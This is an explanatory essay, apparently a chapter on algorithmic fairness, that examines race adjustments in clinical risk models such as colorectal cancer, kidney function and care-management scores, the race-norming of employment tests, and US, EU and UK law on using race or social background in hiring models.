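People whose parent or sibling had colorectal cancer are more likely to get it themselves, so doctors often screen them earlier. Several studies have found that white patients know their family history better and that doctors document it better for them. An entry of "no family history" can mean that no relative had the disease, that the patient did not know, or that nobody asked.

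Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested race adjustment in a model of colorectal cancer risk. Their data came from a study that recruited people from 2002 to 2009, mainly at community health centres in twelve southeastern US states. The sample was 77,836 people aged 40 to 74 without colorectal cancer, 69 percent of them Black. Over the next ten years, 1.5 percent of the Black participants and 1.3 percent of the white participants developed the disease, although the Black participants were younger. Yet only 5.9 percent of Black participants reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4 percent of white participants, and more Black participants said they did not know (7.2 against 4.4 percent).

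The blind model used family history and the other covariates in a government risk calculator, such as age, sex, earlier screening and smoking. The aware model added an indicator for Black participants and an interaction between that indicator and family history. The table shows the odds of cancer that each model predicts for people who are otherwise alike, with the odds for white participants who reported no family history set to 1. For a rare disease, odds are almost the same as risk.

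| Participant | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

A reported family history raises the odds by 80 percent for white participants and by about 2 percent for Black participants. A model that omits race has to use one weight for everyone, and its estimated increase of 26 percent is too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. Family history is less informative for Black participants, much like the less informative grades in the hiring example.

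The race-blind model underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for white ones. Zink and colleagues ranked the half of the sample not used to fit the models by predicted risk. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the riskier half under the race-blind model and 74.4 percent under the race-aware one, so about 1,600 of the roughly 19,500 places in that half went to different people. The Black share also rose among the riskiest 25, 10 and 1 percent.

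Most of that shift comes from the indicator rather than the interaction. About 94 percent of Black participants reported no family history, and the aware model puts their odds 38 percent above those of similar white participants. Unreported family histories can explain only a small part of this gap. Even if one in ten of these Black participants had an unrecorded family history that raised their odds by 80 percent, the group's average odds would rise by only 8 percent. Zink and colleagues think other causes contribute, including unequal screening, access to care and environment.

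Under-reporting also can't fully explain why a reported family history predicts so little for Black participants. Even if many people with a family history don't report it, those who do should still be at higher risk. For the link to vanish, many of the positive reports would have to be wrong too, or family history would have to matter less in this group for some other reason. Chance may contribute, but the upper end of the confidence interval for Black participants is only 1.34. The pattern held when Zink and colleagues coded "don't know" differently, and when they added education, income and insurance to the model. The race-aware model can use the pattern even if its cause is unknown, but a hospital that wants better records would need to know which errors to fix.

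The aware model ranked people by risk only slightly better than the blind model. It had a 61.3 percent chance of giving a higher risk to someone who developed cancer than to someone who did not, compared with 60.6 percent for the blind model and 50 percent for guessing. Among Black participants alone, the figure was 60.8 percent for the blind model and 61.1 percent for the aware model. As with the grade penalty, including the attribute mainly moved one group's scores relative to the other's.

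### The kidney equation

In kidney care, a race term raised estimates of Black patients' kidney function, which put them at a disadvantage by making their kidneys appear healthier. Measuring how fast the kidneys filter waste from the blood is slow and awkward, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Creatinine also depends on muscle mass and diet, so two people with the same level can have different kidney function.

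According to *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021), developers of an equation for estimating kidney function added a race term after noticing that the equation consistently underestimated the kidney function of Black patients. In the 2009 version from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), the term multiplies a Black patient's estimate by 1.159.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.4 milligrams per decilitre, several times the normal level, the 2009 equation estimates a filtration rate of 18.5 if he is not Black and 18.5 × 1.159 = 21.5 if he is. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20, so only the non-Black man qualifies. A Black man's estimate would reach 20 only when the same creatinine gave a non-Black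 man of his age an estimate of 17.3. If their kidney function were falling by 3 units a year, the Black man would qualify about eleven months later than a non-Black man with the same creatinine levels.

The race adjustment for kidney function is statistically the same as the correction for a grade penalty, but a higher kidney function estimate made a patient look less ill. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

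In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended an equation without race. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives the man in the example 19.8 whatever his race, so he now qualifies. The new figure is lower than the old one for Black patients and higher for everyone else.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some people saw the change as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought a yes-or-no race variable had never had scientific merit. The accuracy data partly support both views. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, who published the 2021 equation, compared estimates with directly measured filtration rates. The old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, so its race term was too large. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 units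 and overestimates other people's by 3.9. The new error for Black patients is about as large as the old one, but it leads to earlier rather than later care.

The national transplant network has required the race-free equation for new patients on the waiting list since 27 July 2022. The rule did not help Black patients already on the list, so the network later told hospitals to recalculate their waiting times. Estimates of the overall effect are mostly projections. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* cites a projection that nationwide use would reclassify 584,000 Black adults to a more advanced stage of kidney disease and allow 41,800 more referrals to specialists.

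Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 affected patients in the Philadelphia area received a transplant in 2023. Some of them might have had one that year anyway, and since donor kidneys are scarce, moving one patient up the waiting list moves another down. The change therefore mostly made the order of waiting fairer rather than adding transplants.

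A lower estimate of kidney function doesn't always benefit the patient. Doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses and to decide whether someone may donate a kidney, so an underestimate can mean too small a dose or an unnecessary refusal. Hospitals would need to use the same equation for every purpose to be consistent, and they do not yet. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and American pharmacy organisations called for a switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions. In October, McGovern (2026) wrote in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems had adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

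### A score that left race out and measured the wrong thing

The developers of a third formula, a commercial risk score, excluded race from the start. Large American health systems use the score to allocate expensive places in care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score at a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the programme and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. At the 3 percent cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes,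 anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

The score predicted how much a patient would cost the following year, not how ill they would be. Its cost predictions were fair by the standard of calibration. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, even for insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce the care Black patients receive. Patients who get less treatment cost less, so their scores made them look healthier.

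Adding race to this model would not have solved the problem, which came from using cost as the outcome. Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same costs, so adding race would have raised Black patients' predicted costs by only a few percent on average.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, all without race, that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores under each model. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the whole sample.

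| Outcome predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for more of the chronic illness that the programme is meant to manage, but less of the spending. In another calculation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the original score's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the last patients chosen from each group were equally ill. The Black share of the top 3 percent rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent is a ceiling rather than a target, because the calculation uses the illnesses patients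 turned out to have, which a score can only estimate.

Doctors corrected little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationally. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the company kept the same covariates and method but changed the outcome the model predicted to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. A law firm that trained its hiring model on promotions could face the same choice, and predicting a better outcome might help first-generation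 applicants more than any decision about including their background.

### Keeping race or replacing it

Some researchers defend race terms because disease is more common in some groups than a model's other variables would predict. In an example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a diabetes model that uses only age and body mass index overestimates the risk for white patients and underestimates it for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, so it fails to recommend screening for some people who need it. Adding race corrects these errors. Zink and colleagues' cancer model shows that the correction can direct more care to Black patients, the opposite of what Vyas and colleagues feared.

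Opponents reply that race does not cause diabetes or kidney disease. A race term may lead doctors to treat a social difference as a biological one, and make patients feel that they are getting a separate standard of care. Race can also be hard to assign. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to ask or guess whether a patient was "Black, White, or other" before the heart-risk calculator would work. For someone with one Black and one white parent, that choice changed the result of the 2009 kidney equation by 16 percent.

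Many opponents of using race in risk scores would replace it with the factors it stands for. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) tried a version of the diabetes model that left out race and added waist size, past weight, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and whether the patient had enough to eat. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease also omit race, and doctors can add a measure of deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood. For first-generation graduates, the equivalent would be hours of paid work during term or the quality of their school, which can help a model distinguish a prosperous builder's daughter from a student who worked nights.

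The approach works only if the replacements capture what makes the groups differ, and they often don't. In Zink and colleagues' data, the difference in family history remained after controlling for education, income and insurance. Records of these causes can also be worse for the group they are meant to help, as they were for family history.

A better measurement of the patient's own condition avoids some of these difficulties. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood that indicates kidney function, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate than those using creatinine alone, and left smaller differences between Black and other participants. Adding cystatin C is like adding a work test to the grades. It costs more than using creatinine alone because laboratories have to run a second test.

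The United States is moving slowly towards removing race from clinical tools. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have given up race-based tools. The Philadelphia coalition has also dropped race from a lung-function test, a calculator for birth after a caesarean, and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. In New York City, CERCA, a coalition against racism in clinical algorithms, reported after its first two years that seven health systems had removed the adjustment from one of its three priority tools. CHCF, a Californian health foundation, attributes the slow pace to divided responsibility, because clinicians, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers each control part of a tool and none can easily retire it alone.

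### How much patients gain

Even where a race-aware model is clearly more accurate, patients may gain little from it. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated the gain for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They assumed that recommended models that include race were correct. They then produced a race-blind version of each by averaging each person's predictions across races, weighted by how common each race is among people whose other covariates are the same.

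To compare the two, they counted the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease as one unit. They inferred the burden of treatment, including side effects and inconvenience, from the threshold doctors use. Guidelines recommend statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, for people with at least a 7.5 percent risk of heart disease. At that risk the expected benefit should equal the burden, so the burden of treating one person is 0.075 units.

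Suppose a Black patient's true risk is 8.5 percent, but the race-blind model puts it at 7 percent, below the 7.5 percent threshold for a statin. He goes untreated and loses 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01 units. A hundred such mistakes do about as much harm as failing to treat one person who would certainly have developed heart disease.

| Disease | Same decision from both models | Gain from the aware model, per 10,000 people | Benefit of the blind model over treating or screening nobody, per 10,000 people |
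|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

The gains are small because few people are close enough to the threshold for race to change the decision, and those people have little to gain or lose from it. No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people for any of the diseases. Still, a gain of 2 units per 10,000 would total 10,000 units if doctors assessed 50 million people. Coots and colleagues also warn that the race-aware model could make matters worse if the recorded difference between groups comes from unequal diagnosis.

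The result changes when treatment is scarce. If there were only enough statins for the riskiest quarter of people, the treatment threshold would be about 12 percent. A Black patient with a true risk of 13 percent whom the blind model puts at 11 percent would then miss treatment and lose 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055 units, more than five times as much as the patient in the earlier example. At this threshold, the blind model gains Black patients about 533 units per 10,000 people, and the aware model gains them about 80 more.

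Hiring is closer to the second situation. An employer with 200 jobs stops making offers when the jobs are filled, even if the next applicant would benefit from one. The small average gains estimated for screening are therefore a poor guide to how much an aware model would benefit first-generation applicants or patients waiting for a kidney.

Better predictions also cannot improve what happens after the decision. Coots and colleagues note that Black women in the United States are less likely than white women to get breast cancer, but their death rate from it is 40 percent higher. A risk score that included race would correctly give many of them a lower risk of developing the disease, but it would not improve the treatment they receive once they have it.

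## What employers may do with the attribute: adjusted test scores and the law since

American employers have less freedom than hospitals to include race in a formula. In 1991 Congress banned them from adjusting test scores by race, after a federal agency had done so with job applicants' scores for a decade. The dispute over that practice was about whether a fair test is one that makes accurate predictions for each group or one that wrongly rejects the same share of good workers in each group.

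### Scores relative to one's own group

The General Aptitude Test Battery measured reasoning, perception and dexterity. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supplied it to state job centres, which used it to choose which applicants to send to employers. Gottfredson (1994) writes in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that by 1980 the service had concluded that the test predicted performance in virtually every job. But Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1971 that an employer whose test produced a racial gap in hiring must show that the test was related to the job. The service feared that such large gaps would put employers off.

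From 1981 it therefore reported each person's percentile within their own group, with separate tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for anyone else. Job centres sent people to employers in order of these percentiles.

Applicants did not know this. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice, describes a man named Holman who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant he had scored higher than 49 percent of test-takers nationwide.

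The Justice Department regarded the practice as discrimination against white applicants and threatened to sue. In 1986 the Employment Service agreed to stop expanding it until a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had examined it.

### Why the panel defended adjustment

The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) puts the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.3, in its chapter "Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting". The panel found that a single equation for all workers did not underpredict Black workers' performance and, if anything, slightly overpredicted it. Including race in the model would therefore, if anything, have slightly lowered the predictions for Black applicants.

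The panel defended adjustment on a different ground, the test's errors about good workers. Its example was a study of 136 employed carpenters whose supervisors had rated them. The last row of the table shows Gottfredson's calculation of what would happen if Black carpenters' scores rose until good Black workers passed about as often as good white ones.

| Carpenters | Good workers: passed / failed | Poor workers: passed / failed |
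|---|---|---|
| White (91) | 60 / 11 | 9 / 11 |
| Black (45), actual scores | 8 / 8 | 5 / 24 |
| Black (45), adjusted scores | 14 / 2 | 17 / 12 |

On the actual scores, half of the good Black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15 percent of the good white ones. Among the poor performers, 45 percent of white carpenters passed, compared with 17 percent of Black carpenters.

A weak test produces this pattern even when it predicts equally well for both groups. Suppose the groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart and the correlation with performance is 0.3. Their average performance then differs by only 0.3 standard deviations. Among people who perform equally well, the gap in test scores is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91 standard deviations. This gap would be zero with a perfect test and a full standard deviation with a useless one. The panel considered adding this amount to minority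 applicants' scores and found that the result was almost the same as the Employment Service's percentiles.

The panel acknowledged that the errors came from low scores, not race, so a white applicant with a low score faced the same risk of wrongful rejection. But it judged that the harm from the test's inadequacies should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by past and present discrimination.

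The panel also estimated how much adjustment would weaken the scores' prediction of performance. If 30 percent of applicants belonged to a minority and job centres referred a fifth of the majority, they would refer only 4 percent of the minority using raw scores and 20 percent using adjusted scores. Adjustment would lower the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if the equation used for both groups overpredicted minority performance. The panel considered the loss trivial for an employer choosing one applicant in three, but larger for one with ten or twenty candidates per job.

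The panel did propose telling employers which group each percentile was based on and adding a second figure, the person's chance of being an above-average worker. Someone at the 16th percentile of all test-takers would still have a 38 percent chance, so a low score was weak evidence of below-average work.

### The case against

Gottfredson's row in the table gives the figures the panel left out. Adjustment lets six more good Black carpenters pass, but also twelve more poor ones. Of the Black carpenters who pass, 55 percent would be poor workers, compared with 13 percent of the white carpenters who pass. Adjustment would also reduce the number of Black carpenters the test classifies correctly from 32 to 26, out of 45.

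The tradeoff would usually be less stark. Supervisors rated 78 percent of the white carpenters as good and only 36 percent of the Black ones, a gap of more than one standard deviation, whereas the panel's typical figures imply a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The calculation also lets the number who pass grow from 82 to 100, but an employer with only 82 jobs would have to raise the pass mark. Both sides rely on the supervisors' ratings, which could be biased.

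Gottfredson also raises objections that don't depend on the carpenters. Adjustment raises the score of every Black and Hispanic applicant but of no low-scoring white applicant, so the remedy doesn't match the wrong. When job centres refer people from the top down, it mainly helps the highest-scoring minority applicants, not those whom the test wrongly rejected. Sorting people into good and poor workers also hides differences within each category. And for each applicant who moves up, someone with a higher raw score moves down, a loss that the panel left out of its calculations.

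Gottfredson mainly objects that the panel presented a political choice as a scientific finding. That seems right, since the carpenters' figures can support either side, depending on which mistakes one most wants to avoid. But preferring the most accurate prediction is also a choice about which mistakes matter most.

Unlike both forms of adjustment, correcting for the grade penalty in the hiring example makes predictions more accurate. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance and the average scores of Black and white applicants differ by one standard deviation, an employer should expect a Black applicant to perform 0.3 standard deviations below a white applicant with the same within-group percentile. Congress did not distinguish between the two kinds of adjustment.

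### The ban of 1991

The panel's idea of fairness entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. Gottfredson writes that when the language on fairness drew public attention, the sponsors of the next version accepted a ban to show that theirs was not a "quota bill".

Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (EEOC, 1991) makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs for them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It became part of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Another section of the Act makes it unlawful for any of these five characteristics to be a motivating factor in an employment practice, even if other factors played a part.

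The same Act wrote disparate impact into the statute. Under this doctrine, a practice that disadvantages one group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers cannot use that defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, so an employer that deliberately uses race cannot justify this by proving that race improves its predictions.

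Together these rules block most of the ways to put race into a hiring model. An indicator adds the same amount to every Black applicant's prediction, which is effectively a score adjustment. Separate models give two people with identical files different predictions because of their race. The ban explicitly covers separate cut-offs, the economists' remedy, so even an employer that could include race would have to use the same cut-off for everyone.

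Kim (2022) points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a model built from CVs may not count as an employment test. The motivating-factor rule would still apply to it.

Using race only in training is legally safer, because the finished model gives the same prediction to people with the same file, but it cannot correct a grade penalty. Kim notes that several sellers of screening software advertise this approach. It could still be unlawful if the designer used race to find proxies that shut a group out, and it is open to legal challenge if software removes covariates until the groups' hiring rates match.

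### Is race-aware modelling discrimination?

Some legal scholars, including Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, have assumed that a race-aware model discriminates and asked whether affirmative action law can excuse it. Kim thinks this is the wrong place to start, because many race-conscious steps do not decide anything about an individual by race and so do not need the demanding justification that affirmative action does.

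If supervisors consistently give Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, an employer that notices this and drops the ratings from its model has acted with race in mind. But Kim argues that white applicants have lost nothing they were entitled to, because they had no right to be judged by biased data. The same reasoning applies to gathering more data on a small group, or to changing the outcome that a model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced medical cost with illness.

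At the other extreme, Kim expects courts to reject methods that fix each group's share of the places. The hard cases are models that use race when making predictions. Kim defends some of them, such as a model that gives unstable housing less weight when predicting whether a Black defendant will reoffend, because it is less informative for that group. In that model, race changes the weight given to another factor and doesn't consistently help or hurt.

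One objection comes from the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, under which courts change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If switching an applicant's race in the model changes the result, race seems to have caused it. Kim replies that the comparison should be with the model the designers would have built without considering race, and that no single such model exists, because different samples and methods would have led to different applicants being selected. Lee and colleagues' admissions study supports this, since many applicants' rankings in it depended on chance.

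The reply is stronger for complex models than for simple ones. A simple model with a group indicator gives everyone in the group the same bonus, so the direction of the effect is clear. An employer that compares a blind model with an aware one, as it should to check for harm, also creates the baseline that Kim says is missing, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask for both sets of predictions. Kim wrote that no court had yet decided the question and that some of these uses were legally uncertain.

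### Admissions after 2023, and proxies for race

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the ways Harvard and the University of North Carolina considered race in admissions were unlawful. The majority reasoned that an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others because places are limited, and that universities may not use race as a stand-in for what a person thinks or has experienced. Both points count against an aware model, which treats group membership as evidence about the individual. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they judge each applicant as an individual. The ruling did not concern employers, whom Title VII already restricted.

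The Court also warned universities against achieving the same result indirectly, but it did not settle when a neutral criterion becomes an illegal proxy. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia had replaced its entrance exam with a system that reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school and gave credit for circumstances such as poverty. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the system in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024.

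The Trump administration has taken a stricter view. In February 2025 the Department of Education sent colleges a letter telling them that they could not use non-racial information as a proxy for race, but a federal judge struck the letter down in August. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance advising organisations that receive federal money not to target scholarships at first-generation students if the purpose is to increase the participation of particular racial groups. The department describes its recommendations as non-binding, but an organisation that ignores them risks an investigation.

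States can restrict proxies for the opposite reason, to protect minority applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in hiring.

### Disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

For decades employers have faced what Gottfredson calls a legal bind. Disparate impact law gives them a reason to close racial gaps in hiring, but the ban on different treatment stops them from using race to do it. Since 2025 the federal government has weakened the pressure to close the gaps and strengthened the pressure not to use race.

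In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected that AI hiring tools can contain inherent biases.

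The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further on 9 June, telling the commission that its reading of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the 80 percent rule, was unconstitutional. In the office's view, unequal results matter only as evidence of a hidden intent to discriminate. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that an employer would need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and that courts should presume aptitude tests to be job-related. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the person complaining would have to prove that a specific policy caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative existed.

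Other agencies have followed. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. On 30 June the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the rescission doesn't overturn the Supreme Court decisions of 1979 and 1987 that allowed some such plans.

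Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission also asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. The official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The commission does not appear to have published the rule by early December.

The statute still applies. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. Rejected applicants can sue even if the commission will not help them.

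### Why first-generation status is easier to use

Parents' education is not one of the five characteristics that Title VII protects. Under federal law, a private employer may therefore include first-generation status in a hiring model as an indicator, fit separate models, or set a lower cut-off for the group. This makes the textbook example in De-Arteaga and colleagues' review much easier for an employer to act on than the same example with race as the attribute.

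The same freedom lets an employer use the attribute against first-generation graduates. A firm that trained its model on promotions could lower all their scores, and no federal law protects them as a group.

Race discrimination law indirectly limits both uses, because Black and Hispanic graduates in the United States are more likely than white graduates to be first-generation. A model that marks first-generation applicants down would probably reject more Black and Hispanic applicants, who could bring a disparate-impact claim. A model that marks first-generation applicants up raises the question of whether first-generation status is a proxy for race. An employer has a reason unrelated to race if its own records show that grades understate these graduates' performance. An employer that chose the attribute to hire more Black employees would be legally vulnerable, at least in the Justice Department's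 view.

### The European Union

In the EU an employer may lack the data to build a race-aware model. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters, with limited exceptions. Consent is a doubtful exception in hiring because applicants may feel unable to refuse. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveal these matters indirectly, which includes some proxies. Sex and parents' education are not on the list, so an employer with a good reason can process them under the ordinary rules.

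Equality law adds a second barrier. Direct discrimination, meaning treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, is unlawful in employment with only narrow exceptions, and a sound statistical reason is not usually one of them. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court struck down a provision that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on actuarial data. A hiring model that gave weight to sex would face the same difficulty, however accurate it was. Employers also may not give women automatic priority over equally qualified men, though they may prefer a woman in a tie if they consider each candidate's circumstances.

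Using a proxy can also be direct discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, but at normal height elsewhere. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice said that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it because of the district's ethnic make-up.

The AI Act of 2024 classes hiring systems as high-risk but makes an exception that lets their developers process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The developer has to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. It also proposed postponing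 the high-risk rules for hiring from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. Although the exception allows developers to use sensitive data to check and repair a model, equality law still forbids a model that treats applicants differently by ethnicity.

Legal protection for social background varies within the EU. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on social origin, but it binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. No EU directive extends this ban to private employers. France, however, bars employers from discriminating based on economic vulnerability or place of residence.

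### Social background in the United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability. It does not protect social class or parents' education, so law firms can openly consider school and family background in contextual recruitment. An employer may not do the same with race, except to choose between equally qualified candidates when one belongs to an under-represented group. Good intentions do not make discrimination lawful. In 1990 the House of Lords found that a council had discriminated against a man by giving free swimming to people of pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men.

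British data law lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about particular people. An employer can therefore rely on this permission to check whether its model's predictions are too low for Black applicants, but not to use their ethnicity in making those predictions.

Age discrimination is a less obvious risk. Far fewer people went to university a generation or two ago, so older graduates are more likely than younger ones to be first-generation. A model that marks first-generation applicants down could therefore disadvantage older people, and the employer would have to justify this as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. If the model marks first-generation applicants up, younger applicants could make the same complaint.

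The Act also contains a duty on public bodies to consider how their major decisions affect inequalities linked to social background. Scotland brought it into force in 2018 and Wales in 2021, and the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to do the same in England. The duty does not apply to private employers, so a rejected applicant cannot sue one under it.
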